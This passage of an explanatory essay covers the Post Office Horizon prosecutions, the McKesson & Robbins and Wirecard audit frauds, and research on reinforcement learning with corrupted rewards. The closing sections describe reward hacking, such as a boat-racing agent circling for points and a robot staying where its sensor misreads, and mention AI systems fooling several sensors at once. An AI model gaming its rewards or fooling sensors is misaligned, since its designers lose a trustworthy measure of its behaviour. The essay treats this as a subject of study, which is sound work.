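The Post Office could also prosecute subpostmasters itself, because English law lets private bodies bring criminal cases. It had its own investigators and lawyers, so the organisation claiming the money also decided whether to charge someone with taking it. It brought about 700 of the cases, and public prosecutors brought the rest, including those in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters for benefit fraud with the Post Office's support,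 according to Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

Mayer Brown's *Technology in Disputes* (2025) reports more than 900 convictions, though that figure is usually given for prosecutions. It compares this with only 90 convictions in the preceding 11 years, most of them after Horizon first came into use in 1996. Such a large increase could have meant that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had hidden, but it should also have made the Post Office question whether Horizon was reliable.

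A prosecution might need little evidence besides the shortfall, as in Jo Hamilton's case. The Post Office charged Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, with stealing about £36,000, although its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of theft. It dropped the theft charge after she agreed to plead guilty to false accounting and repay the money.

### One pouch, recorded four times

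The High Court's *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019) lists faults in Horizon and the years in which they occurred. One came to light in October 2015 at Dalmellington in Scotland, where the subpostmaster also ran a part-time "outreach" branch. She sent £8,000 there from the main branch in a sealed, barcoded pouch. On arrival she scanned the barcode and confirmed the delivery, and Horizon added £8,000 to the cash the outreach branch should hold.

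The screen should then have closed, but a fault connected with Horizon's automatic log-out kept it open, and each further press of Enter recorded the same pouch again.

| Action | Cash recorded as received | Cash in the pouch | False shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms the delivery | £8,000 | £8,000 | £0 |
| Presses Enter again | £16,000 | £8,000 | £8,000 |
| Presses Enter again | £24,000 | £8,000 | £16,000 |
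| Presses Enter again | £32,000 | £8,000 | £24,000 |

The Post Office had lost nothing. If the subpostmaster had paid the £24,000, it would have gained £24,000.

She reported the problem and the Post Office corrected the account. Fujitsu then searched its data and found 112 duplicated deliveries going back to 2010, most of them already corrected. This fault was fairly easy to prove, because the main branch's account showed a single pouch leaving and the four entries shared a barcode. A subpostmaster whose shortfall came from a fault within one branch's accounts might have had no second record to compare them with.

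### Bates v Post Office

Alan Bates and 554 other subpostmasters sued the Post Office. Mr Justice Fraser gave the two main judgments in 2019, and the first, in March, dealt with the contracts. The Post Office argued, as it had against Castleton, that a signed branch statement was a settled account and that the subpostmaster had to disprove it.

Fraser rejected this. Under the older contract, the Post Office had to prove that a loss was real and that it came within the clause on negligence, carelessness or error. It also had to investigate fairly before demanding payment. Signing the statement did not settle a shortfall that the subpostmaster had disputed through the helpline. Subpostmasters could not close the account without accepting Horizon's figure, so a signature was not good evidence that they agreed with it.

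The second judgment, in December, dealt with Horizon itself. The claimants argued, according to Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020), that many shortfalls were not real and came from faults in the system or from poor training. Fraser found that faults had repeatedly caused false shortfalls. He described Horizon as "not remotely robust" from 2000 to 2010 and only slightly more robust after that, though he thought better of the version in use from 2017. He also found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the knowledge of the subpostmaster, who was held responsible for those accounts.

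The Post Office's lawyers advised in *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), published by the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, that the Post Office had lost on "virtually every point" apart from the finding on the current system.

Horizon processed the great majority of transactions correctly, but that does not establish that a particular shortfall was real, because prosecutors looked at accounts with money apparently missing, not at a random sample. Suppose, with invented figures, that 12,000 branches each close their accounts 12 times a year, and that a fault produces a large false shortfall in one account out of 2,000. Then 99.95 percent of accounts are free of this error, but the fault still produces 72 large false shortfalls a year. If real thefts produce another 60, then 72 of the 132 large shortfalls, or 55 percent, are false, and an investigator who trusts them all because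 Horizon is nearly always right will be wrong about more than half.

### The criminal convictions

In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions under appeal. It found that the Post Office had known of serious problems with Horizon but had neither investigated them properly nor disclosed them to defendants. The Post Office had treated a shortfall shown by an unreliable system as an "incontrovertible loss" and left the accused to prove that no loss had occurred. The court held that the 39 defendants could not have had a fair trial, and that prosecuting them had been an affront to the public conscience.

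The other three appeals failed because the court decided that those prosecutions had not depended on Horizon's figures. The 39 appeals succeeded because there was no independent evidence of a loss, such as proof that a subpostmaster had banked the missing money. The court did not have to decide whether each of the 39 appellants was innocent.

Appeals took time, and many subpostmasters were too ill or too distrustful of the courts to appeal. Parliament therefore quashed remaining convictions in bulk through the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland. Scotland passed its own act. Ministers accepted that this would clear some people who had stolen money. Parliament's act left out convictions that the Department for Work and Pensions had obtained, and in July 2026 Computer Weekly was still reporting complaints about delays in reviewing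 them.

Cases have also arisen from Capture, an accounting program that branches ran from floppy disks before Horizon. In March 2026 Lord Beamish, a long-standing campaigner for the subpostmasters, told the House of Lords that fewer than 30 people had Capture cases. The first had reached the Court of Appeal, and the Post Office was opposing it.

### The presumption that a computer was working

Courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence that it was not. A computer's output therefore remains an evidential record that can be rebutted, whereas the enrolled-bill rule forbids rebuttal altogether. According to Mason's *The presumption that computers are reliable*, the threshold for challenging the presumption is low in principle. After a successful challenge, whoever relies on the output must prove it reliable, and in a criminal trial the prosecution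 must do so to the criminal standard.

Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 used to require a party relying on a computer's record to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, the body that reviews English law. The repeal took effect in 2000, as Horizon was being introduced in branches.

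Section 69 gave less protection than its wording suggests. In *R v Shephard*, a shoplifting case of the early 1990s, the House of Lords held that a store detective familiar with the shop's tills could give the necessary evidence about them. A Fujitsu employee could probably have given similar evidence about Horizon, sincerely, while a fault went unnoticed. The section would at least have required someone to vouch for the system in every case, and given the defence a witness to question.

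### Rebutting it without seeing the system

A subpostmaster saw a total on a screen and some printed reports, while Fujitsu had the detailed transaction data, the engineers' reports and a log of known errors. As Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out, subpostmasters were neither computer experts nor forensic accountants, so they could not find the faults themselves. To persuade a court to order disclosure, they needed some reason to think Horizon had gone wrong in their branch, but the best evidence of that was in the documents they had not seen.

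Even a defendant with an expert witness could be convicted. The Post Office accused Seema Misra, a subpostmaster in Surrey, of stealing about £74,000. At her trial in 2010, her lawyers argued that Horizon might be at fault, and their expert asked for more data. Around the same time, Fujitsu told the Post Office about a fault that had caused errors in the accounts of dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. The jury convicted Misra, who was pregnant, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison.

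It is unclear how much of this to blame on the presumption. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, an article on a news site about the affair, says its author knows of no subpostmaster's case in which anyone quoted the presumption. Castleton's burden of proof came from the rule about settled accounts. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated* attributes the wrongful convictions to deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which changing the presumption would not by itself prevent.

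But the presumption can matter even when nobody cites it. Prosecutors need not call a witness about the computer unless the defence raises a problem, and if they never have to check whether the system works, they are less likely to discover its faults. The defence is also less likely to challenge the presumption when the prosecution discloses less to it.

### The case for keeping some presumption

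Most computer evidence differs from Horizon's. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister, said an estimated 90 percent of criminal cases involve some computer evidence for the prosecution, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026* (2026). Much of it is routine, such as CCTV footage or notes from a hospital emergency department. Levitt, a former defence barrister, warned that defence lawyers would make prosecutors prove the reliability of every device if the law let them. In rape and domestic abuse cases, the evidence often includes social media messages. Most of the companies that carry these messages are abroad, and British police can't compel them to certify that their systems worked.

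A strict rule can misfire, as it did in *DPP v McKeown*, a drink-driving case decided in 1997 under section 69. The clock in a police station's breath-testing machine was wrong by about an hour. The defence argued that the machine had therefore not been operating properly, and a lower court threw out the conviction. The case had to go to the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, which restored the conviction because the clock had no effect on the measurement of alcohol.

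There is also better reason to presume that a breathalyser works. The government approves each model, and the machine tests itself on a sample of known alcohol content before and after the driver blows into it. Horizon had no comparable check against a known amount of cash in each branch. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on the use of AI in criminal justice, proposed three tiers of scrutiny for digital evidence. One tier would cover regulated devices that follow fixed rules, presumably including breathalysers.

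The presumption that computers work correctly speeds up litigation by avoiding a technical examination, but that examination might have revealed a fault. Saving court time is a benefit only if the untested evidence is mostly sound. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, suggests that people trust computers in court because computers do impressive things elsewhere.

### Reform since 2025

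On 21 January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption. It suggested that the law might distinguish general digital material, such as text messages, from evidence that a computer system generates. A shortfall would belong in the second group, since no person wrote it down. The call for evidence closed that April, and the government had not settled on a reform when the House of Lords debated the Victims and Courts Bill early in 2026.

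In February Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing back section 69. She argued that a lone defendant cannot look inside a corporation's "black box" (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, February 2026). By 10 March she had narrowed the proposal (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 10 March 2026). The new version would have abolished the presumption but allowed computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if the court thought nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied it was reliable.

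Levitt replied that the responses to the call for evidence had shown no consensus, even on whether there was a problem, and that experts who wanted reform disagreed about what counted as computer evidence. She also said that without the presumption the prosecution would have to prove reliability "in every single case". That objection is strong against restoring section 69 but weaker against the March amendment, which let unchallenged evidence in without proof. Her better point was that the amendment still covered police body-camera video and single phone messages, which defence lawyers could challenge for tactical reasons, and that a mistake in an act of Parliament would be hard to undo.

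Earlier in the debate Lord Arbuthnot, another veteran of the subpostmasters' campaign, had given examples of stricter rules abroad, citing a letter from Levitt. He said France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, Germany requires systems to meet formal test protocols, and India has a strict statutory procedure for authentication. He added that criminal justice in those countries had not stopped working. Levitt accepted that the comparisons needed more work.

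The government chose to use court rules, which are quicker to make and easier to change than statutes. Levitt said the Lord Chancellor would invite the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, an independent body that writes the rules for criminal courts, to require extra safeguards and fuller disclosure where computer-generated evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law without it.

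A rule of that kind would have covered the Horizon prosecutions, many of which had little evidence of a loss apart from the shortfall. It also partly answers Baroness Kidron, who asked how defendants could contest evidence from a system they cannot examine. Levitt replied that once a defendant raises a real issue, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was working. Misra struggled to get the material she needed to raise one, so the duty to disclose matters more than who bears the burden of proof afterwards. That duty still depends on the prosecutor being honest and knowing what the supplier knows.

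The committee's first steps have been small. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) included an item on computer evidence, but the item's stated aim was to encourage compliance with conditions already in statute. The committee's next set of amendments, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), dated 29 June, contains nothing on the reliability of computer evidence and left the presumption unchanged. Most of the amendments took effect in October.

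New criminal rules would not help someone in Castleton's position, because the Post Office sued him in a civil court. Arbuthnot asked for matching changes to the civil rules, and Levitt promised only to discuss them.

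## McKesson and Robbins, Wirecard and the audit of events behind the books

Horizon showed money missing from branches that had lost nothing, whereas the books of the American drug company McKesson & Robbins and the German payments company Wirecard showed goods and money that did not exist. Auditors are outside accountants who give investors an independent opinion on a company's accounts. They treat the books as evidential records, but the auditors at both companies approved false accounts for years because much of the evidence they compared with the books was also false.

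### An invented trade in crude drugs

F. Donald Coster, the president of McKesson & Robbins, was really Philip Musica, who had earlier convictions for commercial fraud. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated after the fraud at the company came to light in December 1938. The summary of its 1940 report, reprinted in the SEC's *Accounting Series Releases* (1968), describes how Coster and three of his brothers, all using false names, invented a foreign trade in crude drugs, the raw materials for medicines. One brother was the company's assistant treasurer, and another ran its shipping and warehousing in Bridgeport, Connecticut. The third worked outside the company and managed the firms it supposedly traded with.

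From 1935, McKesson supposedly bought the drugs from five Canadian suppliers, which stored them in their own warehouses. A sales agent, W. W. Smith & Company, supposedly sold them abroad and shipped them directly to the customers. A Montreal bank, Manning & Company, supposedly collected the customers' money and paid the suppliers. The customers were real firms, but they had not bought the drugs. The suppliers, the agent and the bank were either fictitious or fronts for Coster.

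Each invented deal had a full set of papers, including a purchase order, invoices, a shipping notice and a note from Manning that the customer had paid. Staff who also handled the company's real business entered the invented deals in the same ledgers as the real ones. At the end of 1937 the company reported assets of more than $87 million, of which about $19 million did not exist. The false assets were $10 million of inventory, $9 million owed by customers and $75,000 in cash.

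Before 1931 the company had paid real cash for the imaginary drugs. About $24.8 million left the McKesson companies in connection with the trade, and all but $2.9 million came back, disguised as customers' payments or transfers from Manning. An auditor checking the company's bank account would have seen real money leave and return, but those payments were not evidence of the sales recorded in the books to explain them. The SEC concluded that many accountants had relied far too heavily on checking cash as proof that everything else was genuine.

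### Checking papers against papers

Price, Waterhouse & Co. audited Coster's businesses for 14 years. According to a committee of the American Institute of Accountants (1939), the profession's national body, the auditors said they had compared stock sheets with stock records, and prices with invoices and trade journals. They said they had checked customers' balances, including more than 700 in crude drugs at the end of 1937, against shipping papers and later payments. After 1934 they also received letters that Coster's associates had forged in the names of the five suppliers, posted directly to the auditors' offices and confirming how much stock each supplier held.

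The records all agreed, and no customer in the foreign drug trade had ever failed to pay. Time's *Price, Water-house Pays* reports that when the news broke, one of the firm's staff exclaimed, "Why, that's the best-run department in the business."

The auditors never wrote to the customers. They discussed doing so with Coster, who asked them not to, and they decided it was unnecessary because the accounts were in such good order and W. W. Smith had guaranteed them against losses of up to $900,000. But the customers were the only parties to the trade whom Coster did not control, so they were the most likely to expose the fraud.

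Price, Waterhouse argued that no practical system could stop a conspiracy led by a company's president, and that such cases were too rare to justify the cost of much more auditing. This suggested that only checking every transaction would have caught Coster. The SEC disagreed, because in a fuller check the same staff would only have read more forged documents of the same kind.

A little arithmetic supports the SEC. Let p be the share of items that are false, d the chance that testing a false item reveals it, and n the number of items tested. If the tests are independent,

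P(finding at least one false item) = 1 − (1 − pd)ⁿ.

When every false item has convincing papers behind it, reading those papers gives a d close to zero, and raising n barely helps. Writing to real customers raises d. About 35 percent of McKesson's customer debts, by value, were fictitious. Suppose the auditors had chosen ten debts to confirm, with each debt's chance of selection proportional to its value, and that a letter about a false debt had only a 50 percent chance of exposing it. They would have had about an 85 percent chance of exposing at least one false debt.

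The 1937 audit took 21,000 hours, so sending ten letters would have added a trivial amount of work. The auditors spent about 97 percent of those hours on parts of the company with no fraud, which held about 70 percent of the reported assets. The SEC found that the auditors had largely done what the profession then considered mandatory, but had not been vigilant enough, since many oddities in the records deserved investigation.

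### The rules of 1939

The Institute changed its rules in May 1939, while the SEC was still preparing its report, and revised them that September. The final version, in the American Institute of Accountants' *Statements on auditing procedure, no. 1-24* (1948), made two previously optional checks standard. Wherever practicable and reasonable, auditors had to attend the company's stocktaking, where they could ask to see test counts. They also had to write directly to customers who owed the company money if those debts were a significant part of its assets. The SEC endorsed both changes.

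Attending the stocktaking would have worked best against Coster before 1935, when the drugs were supposedly in Bridgeport and an auditor could have asked to see them. Once the drugs were supposedly in Canada, the new rules would have let an auditor rely on a letter from whoever was storing them, and Price, Waterhouse already had such letters. For large amounts the rules also required "supplementary inquiries", which might have included checking whether the suppliers were real businesses.

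Seeing the goods is not conclusive either. The Institute warned that auditors are not experts in materials, so an auditor can count drums correctly without knowing what is in them. In the American salad oil scandal of 1963, inspectors approved tanks that held mostly water under a layer of oil.

The SEC was also concerned about who hired the auditors. Coster or the company's comptroller had appointed Price, Waterhouse by letter each year, and the other directors rarely had any say. The SEC proposed that shareholders elect the auditors from candidates nominated by directors who were not company officers. An auditor with that backing would have found it easier to refuse when Coster asked it not to write to customers.

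### Vouching and tracing

Auditors use the term "assertions" for the claims implicit in a set of accounts. Existence is the assertion that a recorded asset or debt was really there on the date of the accounts. Occurrence is the assertion that a recorded transaction took place. Completeness is the assertion that the accounts include everything that belongs in them.

To test the first two, an auditor starts from an entry and looks for the event behind it, which is called vouching. To test completeness, the auditor starts from an event and looks for its entry, which is called tracing. Suppose a wholesaler's books show three deliveries to customers in a week, and three deliveries did leave the warehouse:

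| Delivery | Sales ledger | Goods that left | Vouching | Tracing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | £400 | £400 | Finds the delivery | Finds the entry |
| B | £300 | £300 | Finds the delivery | Finds the entry |
| C | £500 | None | Finds no delivery | Never looks at C |
| D | No entry | £500 | Never looks at D | Finds no entry |
| Total | £1,200 | £1,200 | | |

The totals agree, so comparing them reveals neither error. An auditor who tests every item in only one direction will still miss one of the two. Vouching all three entries shows that C is false but gives the auditor no reason to ask about D, which is not in the ledger. Tracing all three deliveries shows that D was omitted but never leads to C.

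Which direction matters more depends on what the company has to gain. A company that wants to impress investors may invent sales, so its auditors vouch the recorded sales. It may also hide debts, and vouching cannot find a loan that is missing from the books. The auditor has to start with evidence from outside the books, for instance by asking the company's banks what it owes. A trader evading tax has a reason to leave sales out, so an inspector would trace deliveries to the ledger.

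In Kezendirane's order-reconciliation task, only the full list of required orders could reveal the ones an agent had dropped. Tracing likewise needs a starting list that the bookkeeper did not write. A warehouse might number its dispatch notes in sequence, so that a missing one is noticeable. The objection that every check only reads another record still applies to these notes, but they are useful if someone other than the bookkeeper keeps them. At McKesson, neither vouching sales to shipping notices nor tracing notices to sales would have helped on its own, because the forged notices matched the recorded sales.

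### Wirecard's missing €1.9 billion

Wirecard reported large revenues from card payments that three partner companies, in Dubai, Singapore and the Philippines, supposedly processed on its behalf. Its earnings supposedly built up in escrow accounts that a trustee held for it. Wirecard's auditor was EY, one of the world's four largest accounting firms. According to a German court judgment reproduced in WPK Magazin (2026), the auditor had held the post since 2009 and gave unqualified opinions (approval without reservations) on the accounts for 2014 to 2018.

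In June 2020 EY refused to approve Wirecard's 2019 accounts. Two Philippine banks had said that documents showing €1.9 billion in escrow with them were false. That was about a quarter of Wirecard's reported assets. The company admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

The evidence of the escrow balances for earlier years had come from Singapore. Between March 2016 and April 2018, R. Shanmugaratnam, a director of the accounting firm Citadelle, issued 13 letters stating that Citadelle held Wirecard's money in escrow. The Singapore Police Force's *Two Individuals Convicted And Sentenced For Falsification Of Accounts* (2026) puts the false balances at more than €1.1 billion. A Singapore court found that Shanmugaratnam had meant to deceive Wirecard, its subsidiaries or its auditors, and that James O'Sullivan, a British businessman, had instigated five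 of the letters. In January 2026 it sentenced Shanmugaratnam to 10 years in prison and O'Sullivan to six and a half. Both said they would appeal.

Such a letter is called a confirmation. Ideally, the auditor writes to the bank that holds the money, and the bank replies directly. At Wirecard, EY instead accepted letters from a trustee as evidence. Both convicted men had taken instructions from senior Wirecard executives, according to The Week's *Indian-origin Singaporean sentenced to 10 yrs in connection with Wirecard AG fraud* (2026). The letters carried an outside firm's name, but Wirecard's own managers helped determine their contents.

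Letters from a second Singapore firm, Strategic Corporate Investments, would not have added much, because O'Sullivan owned the firm and Shanmugaratnam's brother was its sole director. The brother also signed letters to Wirecard, and in 2024 a court jailed him for four weeks for failing to use reasonable diligence in doing so (Singapore Police Force, *Director Convicted And Jailed Four Weeks For Failing To Use Reasonable Diligence*, 2024).

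### What German courts and regulators have found

Markus Braun, Wirecard's former chief executive, has been on trial in Munich with two others since December 2022. After more than 300 days of hearings, the court plans to give its verdict on 14 January 2027, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Wirecard* (2026).

Prosecutors allege that the defendants invented the partner companies' business. Braun says that the business was real and that others, led by the fugitive former executive Jan Marsalek, stole the profits without his knowledge. The two versions agree on existence, since in both the cash was not in the bank. They disagree on occurrence, meaning whether the recorded business took place. The missing cash cannot settle that question, because the bank account would be empty whether the money was stolen or never earned.

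The judges therefore needed evidence about the payments themselves. In September 2026 the presiding judge, Markus Födisch, said that the court had found no sign that the partner business existed or that anyone had stolen its profits, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Wirecard-Prozess*. He called Braun's account speculation. His remarks leave the defence in a poor position, though the court has not yet reached a verdict. Oliver Bellenhaus, a former Wirecard executive and co-defendant, has confirmed the main points of the prosecution's case.

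Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found in 2023 that EY had breached its professional duties in auditing Wirecard. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new audits of public-interest companies, such as listed ones.

The courts have not decided whether EY owes investors anything. Thousands of investors had hoped to settle common questions in one model case, but in February 2025 Bavaria's highest court held that the applicable version of the model-case law did not cover claims against an auditor over a statutory audit (BayObLG, *Teil-Musterentscheid*, 2025). The Federal Court of Justice upheld that decision in October 2026 (Abendzeitung, *Wirecard-Skandal*, 2026). Investors' lawyers welcomed the ruling because they can now try to restart paused individual lawsuits (*BGH beendet Musterverfahren gegen EY im Fall Wirecard*, 2026).

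Those lawsuits will depend partly on what EY's staff saw and asked at the time. In December 2025, in a case Wirecard's insolvency administrator brought against EY, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that auditors must let the company they audited inspect their working files. The law firm SZA expects the decision to matter in future claims against auditors generally.

### What the American standard now requires

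The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of companies listed in the United States, replaced its rules on confirmations in 2023. Its inspectors had kept finding problems, and it had brought cases against auditors who failed to keep control of the confirmation process, according to the Federal Register (2023). The new standard, *AS 2310* (2023), applies to audits of financial years ending on or after 15 June 2025.

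Under AS 2310 the auditor must choose which items to confirm, send the requests and receive the replies directly. A reply from an unexpected address, or one without a signature or a copy of the original request, may mean someone has intercepted it. If an electronic service carries the messages, the auditor must find out whether the company could override the service's controls, and must not use the service if the company could.

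For cash that someone else holds, the auditor must either get a confirmation or look directly at information kept by a knowledgeable outside source, for example by viewing the account on the bank's secure website. If the auditor's experience shows that neither method is feasible for customers' debts, the auditor may use other evidence, such as later payments and shipping documents, but this exception does not apply to cash. The auditor should also consider asking whoever holds the cash about loans and other liabilities, to test whether the records are complete.

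These rules did not apply to Wirecard, and they might not have exposed the fraud if they had. An auditor might have argued that Citadelle was a knowledgeable outside source, since it claimed to hold the money. But AS 2310 also directs auditors to consider whether the respondent has a motive to mislead them, and to examine the substance of the company's arrangements with third parties. A careful auditor would have asked why a small Singapore accounting firm was holding so much of a company's cash, and contacted the bank directly.

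Controlling how replies reached the auditors would have helped even less at McKesson. The suppliers' letters came straight to the auditors' offices, as AS 2310 now requires, but they were still false because Coster's brother was sending them. Direct delivery protects a reply from tampering on the way, but it doesn't ensure that the sender is telling the truth.

### Why more documents may not help

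Auditors cannot check everything, so they test samples and rely on outside documents, which can be forged. The American Institute of Accountants argued in 1939 that examining every transaction to rule out fraud would cost most businesses far more than it could save them. With a limited budget, an auditor often has to choose between collecting more documents and finding a source that the company's managers do not control.

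Suppose a company's cash is missing and the auditor asks several sources whether it is there. Let c be the chance that the people behind the fraud control all the sources. Let q be the chance that a source outside their control wrongly confirms the money anyway, through carelessness or for a bribe, and assume that such sources err independently. The chance that k sources all confirm money that does not exist is then

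c + (1 − c)qᵏ.

Suppose c is 20 percent and q is 10 percent. One source then fails to expose the fraud 28 percent of the time, two fail 20.8 percent of the time, and ten fail 20 percent of the time. Adding sources shrinks only the second term, so the risk never falls below c. A single source that the fraudsters have only a 1 percent chance of controlling fails 10.9 percent of the time, which makes it more reliable than the other ten combined. The same limit applies when a developer trains an AI system using several sensors that the system can fool all at once.

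At McKesson, the five suppliers, the agent and the bank appeared to be seven separate sources but were effectively one. Establishing that sources are independent is harder than counting their letters, because the auditor has to find out who owns the firms, who pays them and who gave the auditor their addresses.

The McKesson fraud began to unravel in 1938, when the company's treasurer, Julian Thompson, consulted an independent source. The auditors had seen a credit report in the name of the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, vouching for the finances behind W. W. Smith. Thompson had grown suspicious of the drug business, and when he asked Dun & Bradstreet about its reports on the firm, he learned that the agency had not written them.

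## Learning from rewards that may be misreported

Julian Thompson could check a suspicious credit report by asking the agency named on it. An AI system that learns from rewards usually can't do this, because the reward is its only information about how well it is doing. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved that when some rewards are wrong, such a system cannot learn what its designers want without further assumptions, and that it can fail badly even if it treats rewards only as evidence of what they want.

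### True and observed rewards

In their model, an agent moves among a finite number of states, such as being in the kitchen or being in the shower. The true reward T(s) is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how good state s is by the designers' standards. The corruption function C converts the true reward in each state into the number that reaches the agent, which is the observed reward:

O(s) = C(s, T(s)).

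The observed reward is a record of the true reward, which depends on the actual state of the world. The record is accurate in state s if the observed reward C(s, x) equals the true reward x. The agent knows neither T nor C.

In one of their examples, a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits and shows the maximum reading whenever the robot stands in the shower. For the shower, C(s, x) = 1 whatever x is, so a robot that maximises observed reward will stay there. The error doesn't average out over many readings, as random errors would, because the sensor gives the same false reading every time the robot is in the shower.

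Besides tampering and broken sensors, the model covers rewards that don't match what the designers wanted. In a boat-racing game, an agent circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and lost every race. The game counted the hits correctly, but Everitt and colleagues treat the score as corrupt because the designers wanted the boat to win.

They measure an agent's performance by its regret, the true reward it misses compared with an agent that knows T and C from the start. Its worst-case regret is the largest regret it could have in any world the designers consider possible.

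### Two worlds with identical readings

Suppose that rewards take evenly spaced values from 0 to 1, and that every true reward function and every corruption function is possible. The no-free-lunch theorem states that, for any strategy,

worst-case regret ≥ ½ × the highest worst-case regret of any strategy.

Even the cleverest strategy can therefore do no better than halve the worst-case regret of the worst one.

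The proof pairs each world with a mirror world in which the true reward is 1 − T(s) and the corruption function is C′(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x). The observed reward in the mirror world is

C′(s, 1 − T(s)) = C(s, T(s)) = O(s),

which is the same as in the original. An agent that sees the same readings behaves the same way in both worlds, but whatever true reward it earns at each step in one, it earns 1 minus that amount in the other.

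Suppose a robot's reward sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has 100 steps. In one possible world, the readings are correct. In a second, the sensor inverts every reward, so the kitchen is worth 1 and the shower 0. If the robot spends a share p of its time in the shower, its regret is 100(1 − p) in the first world and 100p in the second. It can limit its worst-case regret to 50 by dividing its time equally. A robot that always trusts the sensor, or always distrusts it, risks a regret of 100.

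Everitt and colleagues find the theorem unsurprising because allowing every corruption function removes any connection between the record and the event. But the theorem does show that designers have to decide what kinds of corruption they can rule out.

### Why treating rewards as evidence is not enough

One reasonable assumption is that most readings are right. Everitt and colleagues assume that designers know some states to be safe from corruption, such as those in which the agent is back in the lab, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. They also assume an easy environment, in which the agent can reach any state and stay there, and many states have high rewards.

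Under these assumptions they compared a standard agent, which maximises the reward it expects to observe, with a Bayesian agent, which maximises the expected true reward. The Bayesian agent's objective is therefore event-based, and it uses readings only as evidence of the true reward.

Both agents can fail almost completely. With 100 risky states, each agent's worst-case regret can reach 0.99 per step, even if only two states are corrupt. After visiting every state, the Bayesian agent settles on the one it judges best from its evidence. In one of the possible worlds, that state is really the worst, and the state with the lowest reading is the best. The agent never discovers this, because revisiting either state produces the same false reading as before. An event-based objective gives the agent no reason to seek out false readings, but it doesn't help the agent recognise them.

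A quantilising agent can limit the damage by picking at random from all the states whose observed reward is above a threshold, rather than picking the state with the highest. Suppose there are 2,000 states, two of them corrupt, and the threshold is 0.968. In an easy environment at least 63 states qualify, so the agent has at most about a 3 percent chance of picking a corrupt one. Any other state it picks has a true reward of at least 0.968, so its average regret is no more than about 0.06. The method depends on good states greatly outnumbering corrupt ones, which may not hold in practice because rewards are often sparse.

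Later work assumes narrower kinds of corruption. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) considers language models trained on right-or-wrong rewards that sometimes flip at random. Training still improves the model, but less efficiently, and it settles on a worse result. These flips follow the formula for a log's error rates, f and m, so a developer who can estimate the rates can correct for them. In *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025), an adversary chooses the false rewards but can corrupt only a fraction ε of all rewards on average. The agent can learn approximately, but no method can guarantee an error below a level proportional to √ε. The proof again uses two worlds that an agent can't tell apart from their rewards.

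### Readings taken from elsewhere

The robot's basic difficulty is that it learns the value of the shower only while standing in it, where its sensor doesn't work. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn about the reward of another. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower is useful.

Suppose there are two states, each worth 0 or 1, and at most one of them corrupts the readings an agent takes there. A standard agent reads 0 in the first state and 1 in the second. Either reading could be false, so the true values could be (0, 1), (0, 0) or (1, 1). An agent with decoupled feedback reads the values of both states from each state. If it reads (0, 1) both times, those must be the true values, because otherwise both states would be corrupt.

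If the two sets of readings had disagreed, the agent would have needed a third set. In general, an agent can learn a state's true reward if it observes that reward from at least one state known to be safe, or from more than 2q states when at most q of the observations can be wrong. In the second case, most of the observations must be right.

This result holds only if the agent can reach the places it needs to observe from and the designers have a correct upper limit on the number of corrupt ones. At McKesson, all seven apparent sources were false. An auditor relying on a majority would have needed at least 15 sources, but one source known to be honest would have been enough.

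The result also assumes that errors depend on where the agent takes a reading, which fits a broken sensor better than a mistaken person. If the robot's owner wrongly believes that robots should stand in showers, the robot will get the same wrong answer in every room, so a majority vote will not correct the error.

### One verified round

More information helps only if the agent draws the right conclusion from it. In *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*, Nik Khah (2026) used a game with two buttons, M and W, to test whether language models do this. One button gives 1 point and the other gives none, and a reporter announces the result of each press. The rules state that the reports were accurate through round 4. After that, the buttons' point values may have swapped, the reporter may have started announcing the opposite of every result, or both or neither may have happened. Once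 the reporter starts lying, it lies for the rest of the game. Rounds 7 and 8 use two new buttons, C and D.

| Round | Button | Reported points | Real points if the payouts swapped | Real points if the reporter is lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | M | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | W | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | M | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | W | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 7 | C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 8 | D | 0 | 0 | 1 |

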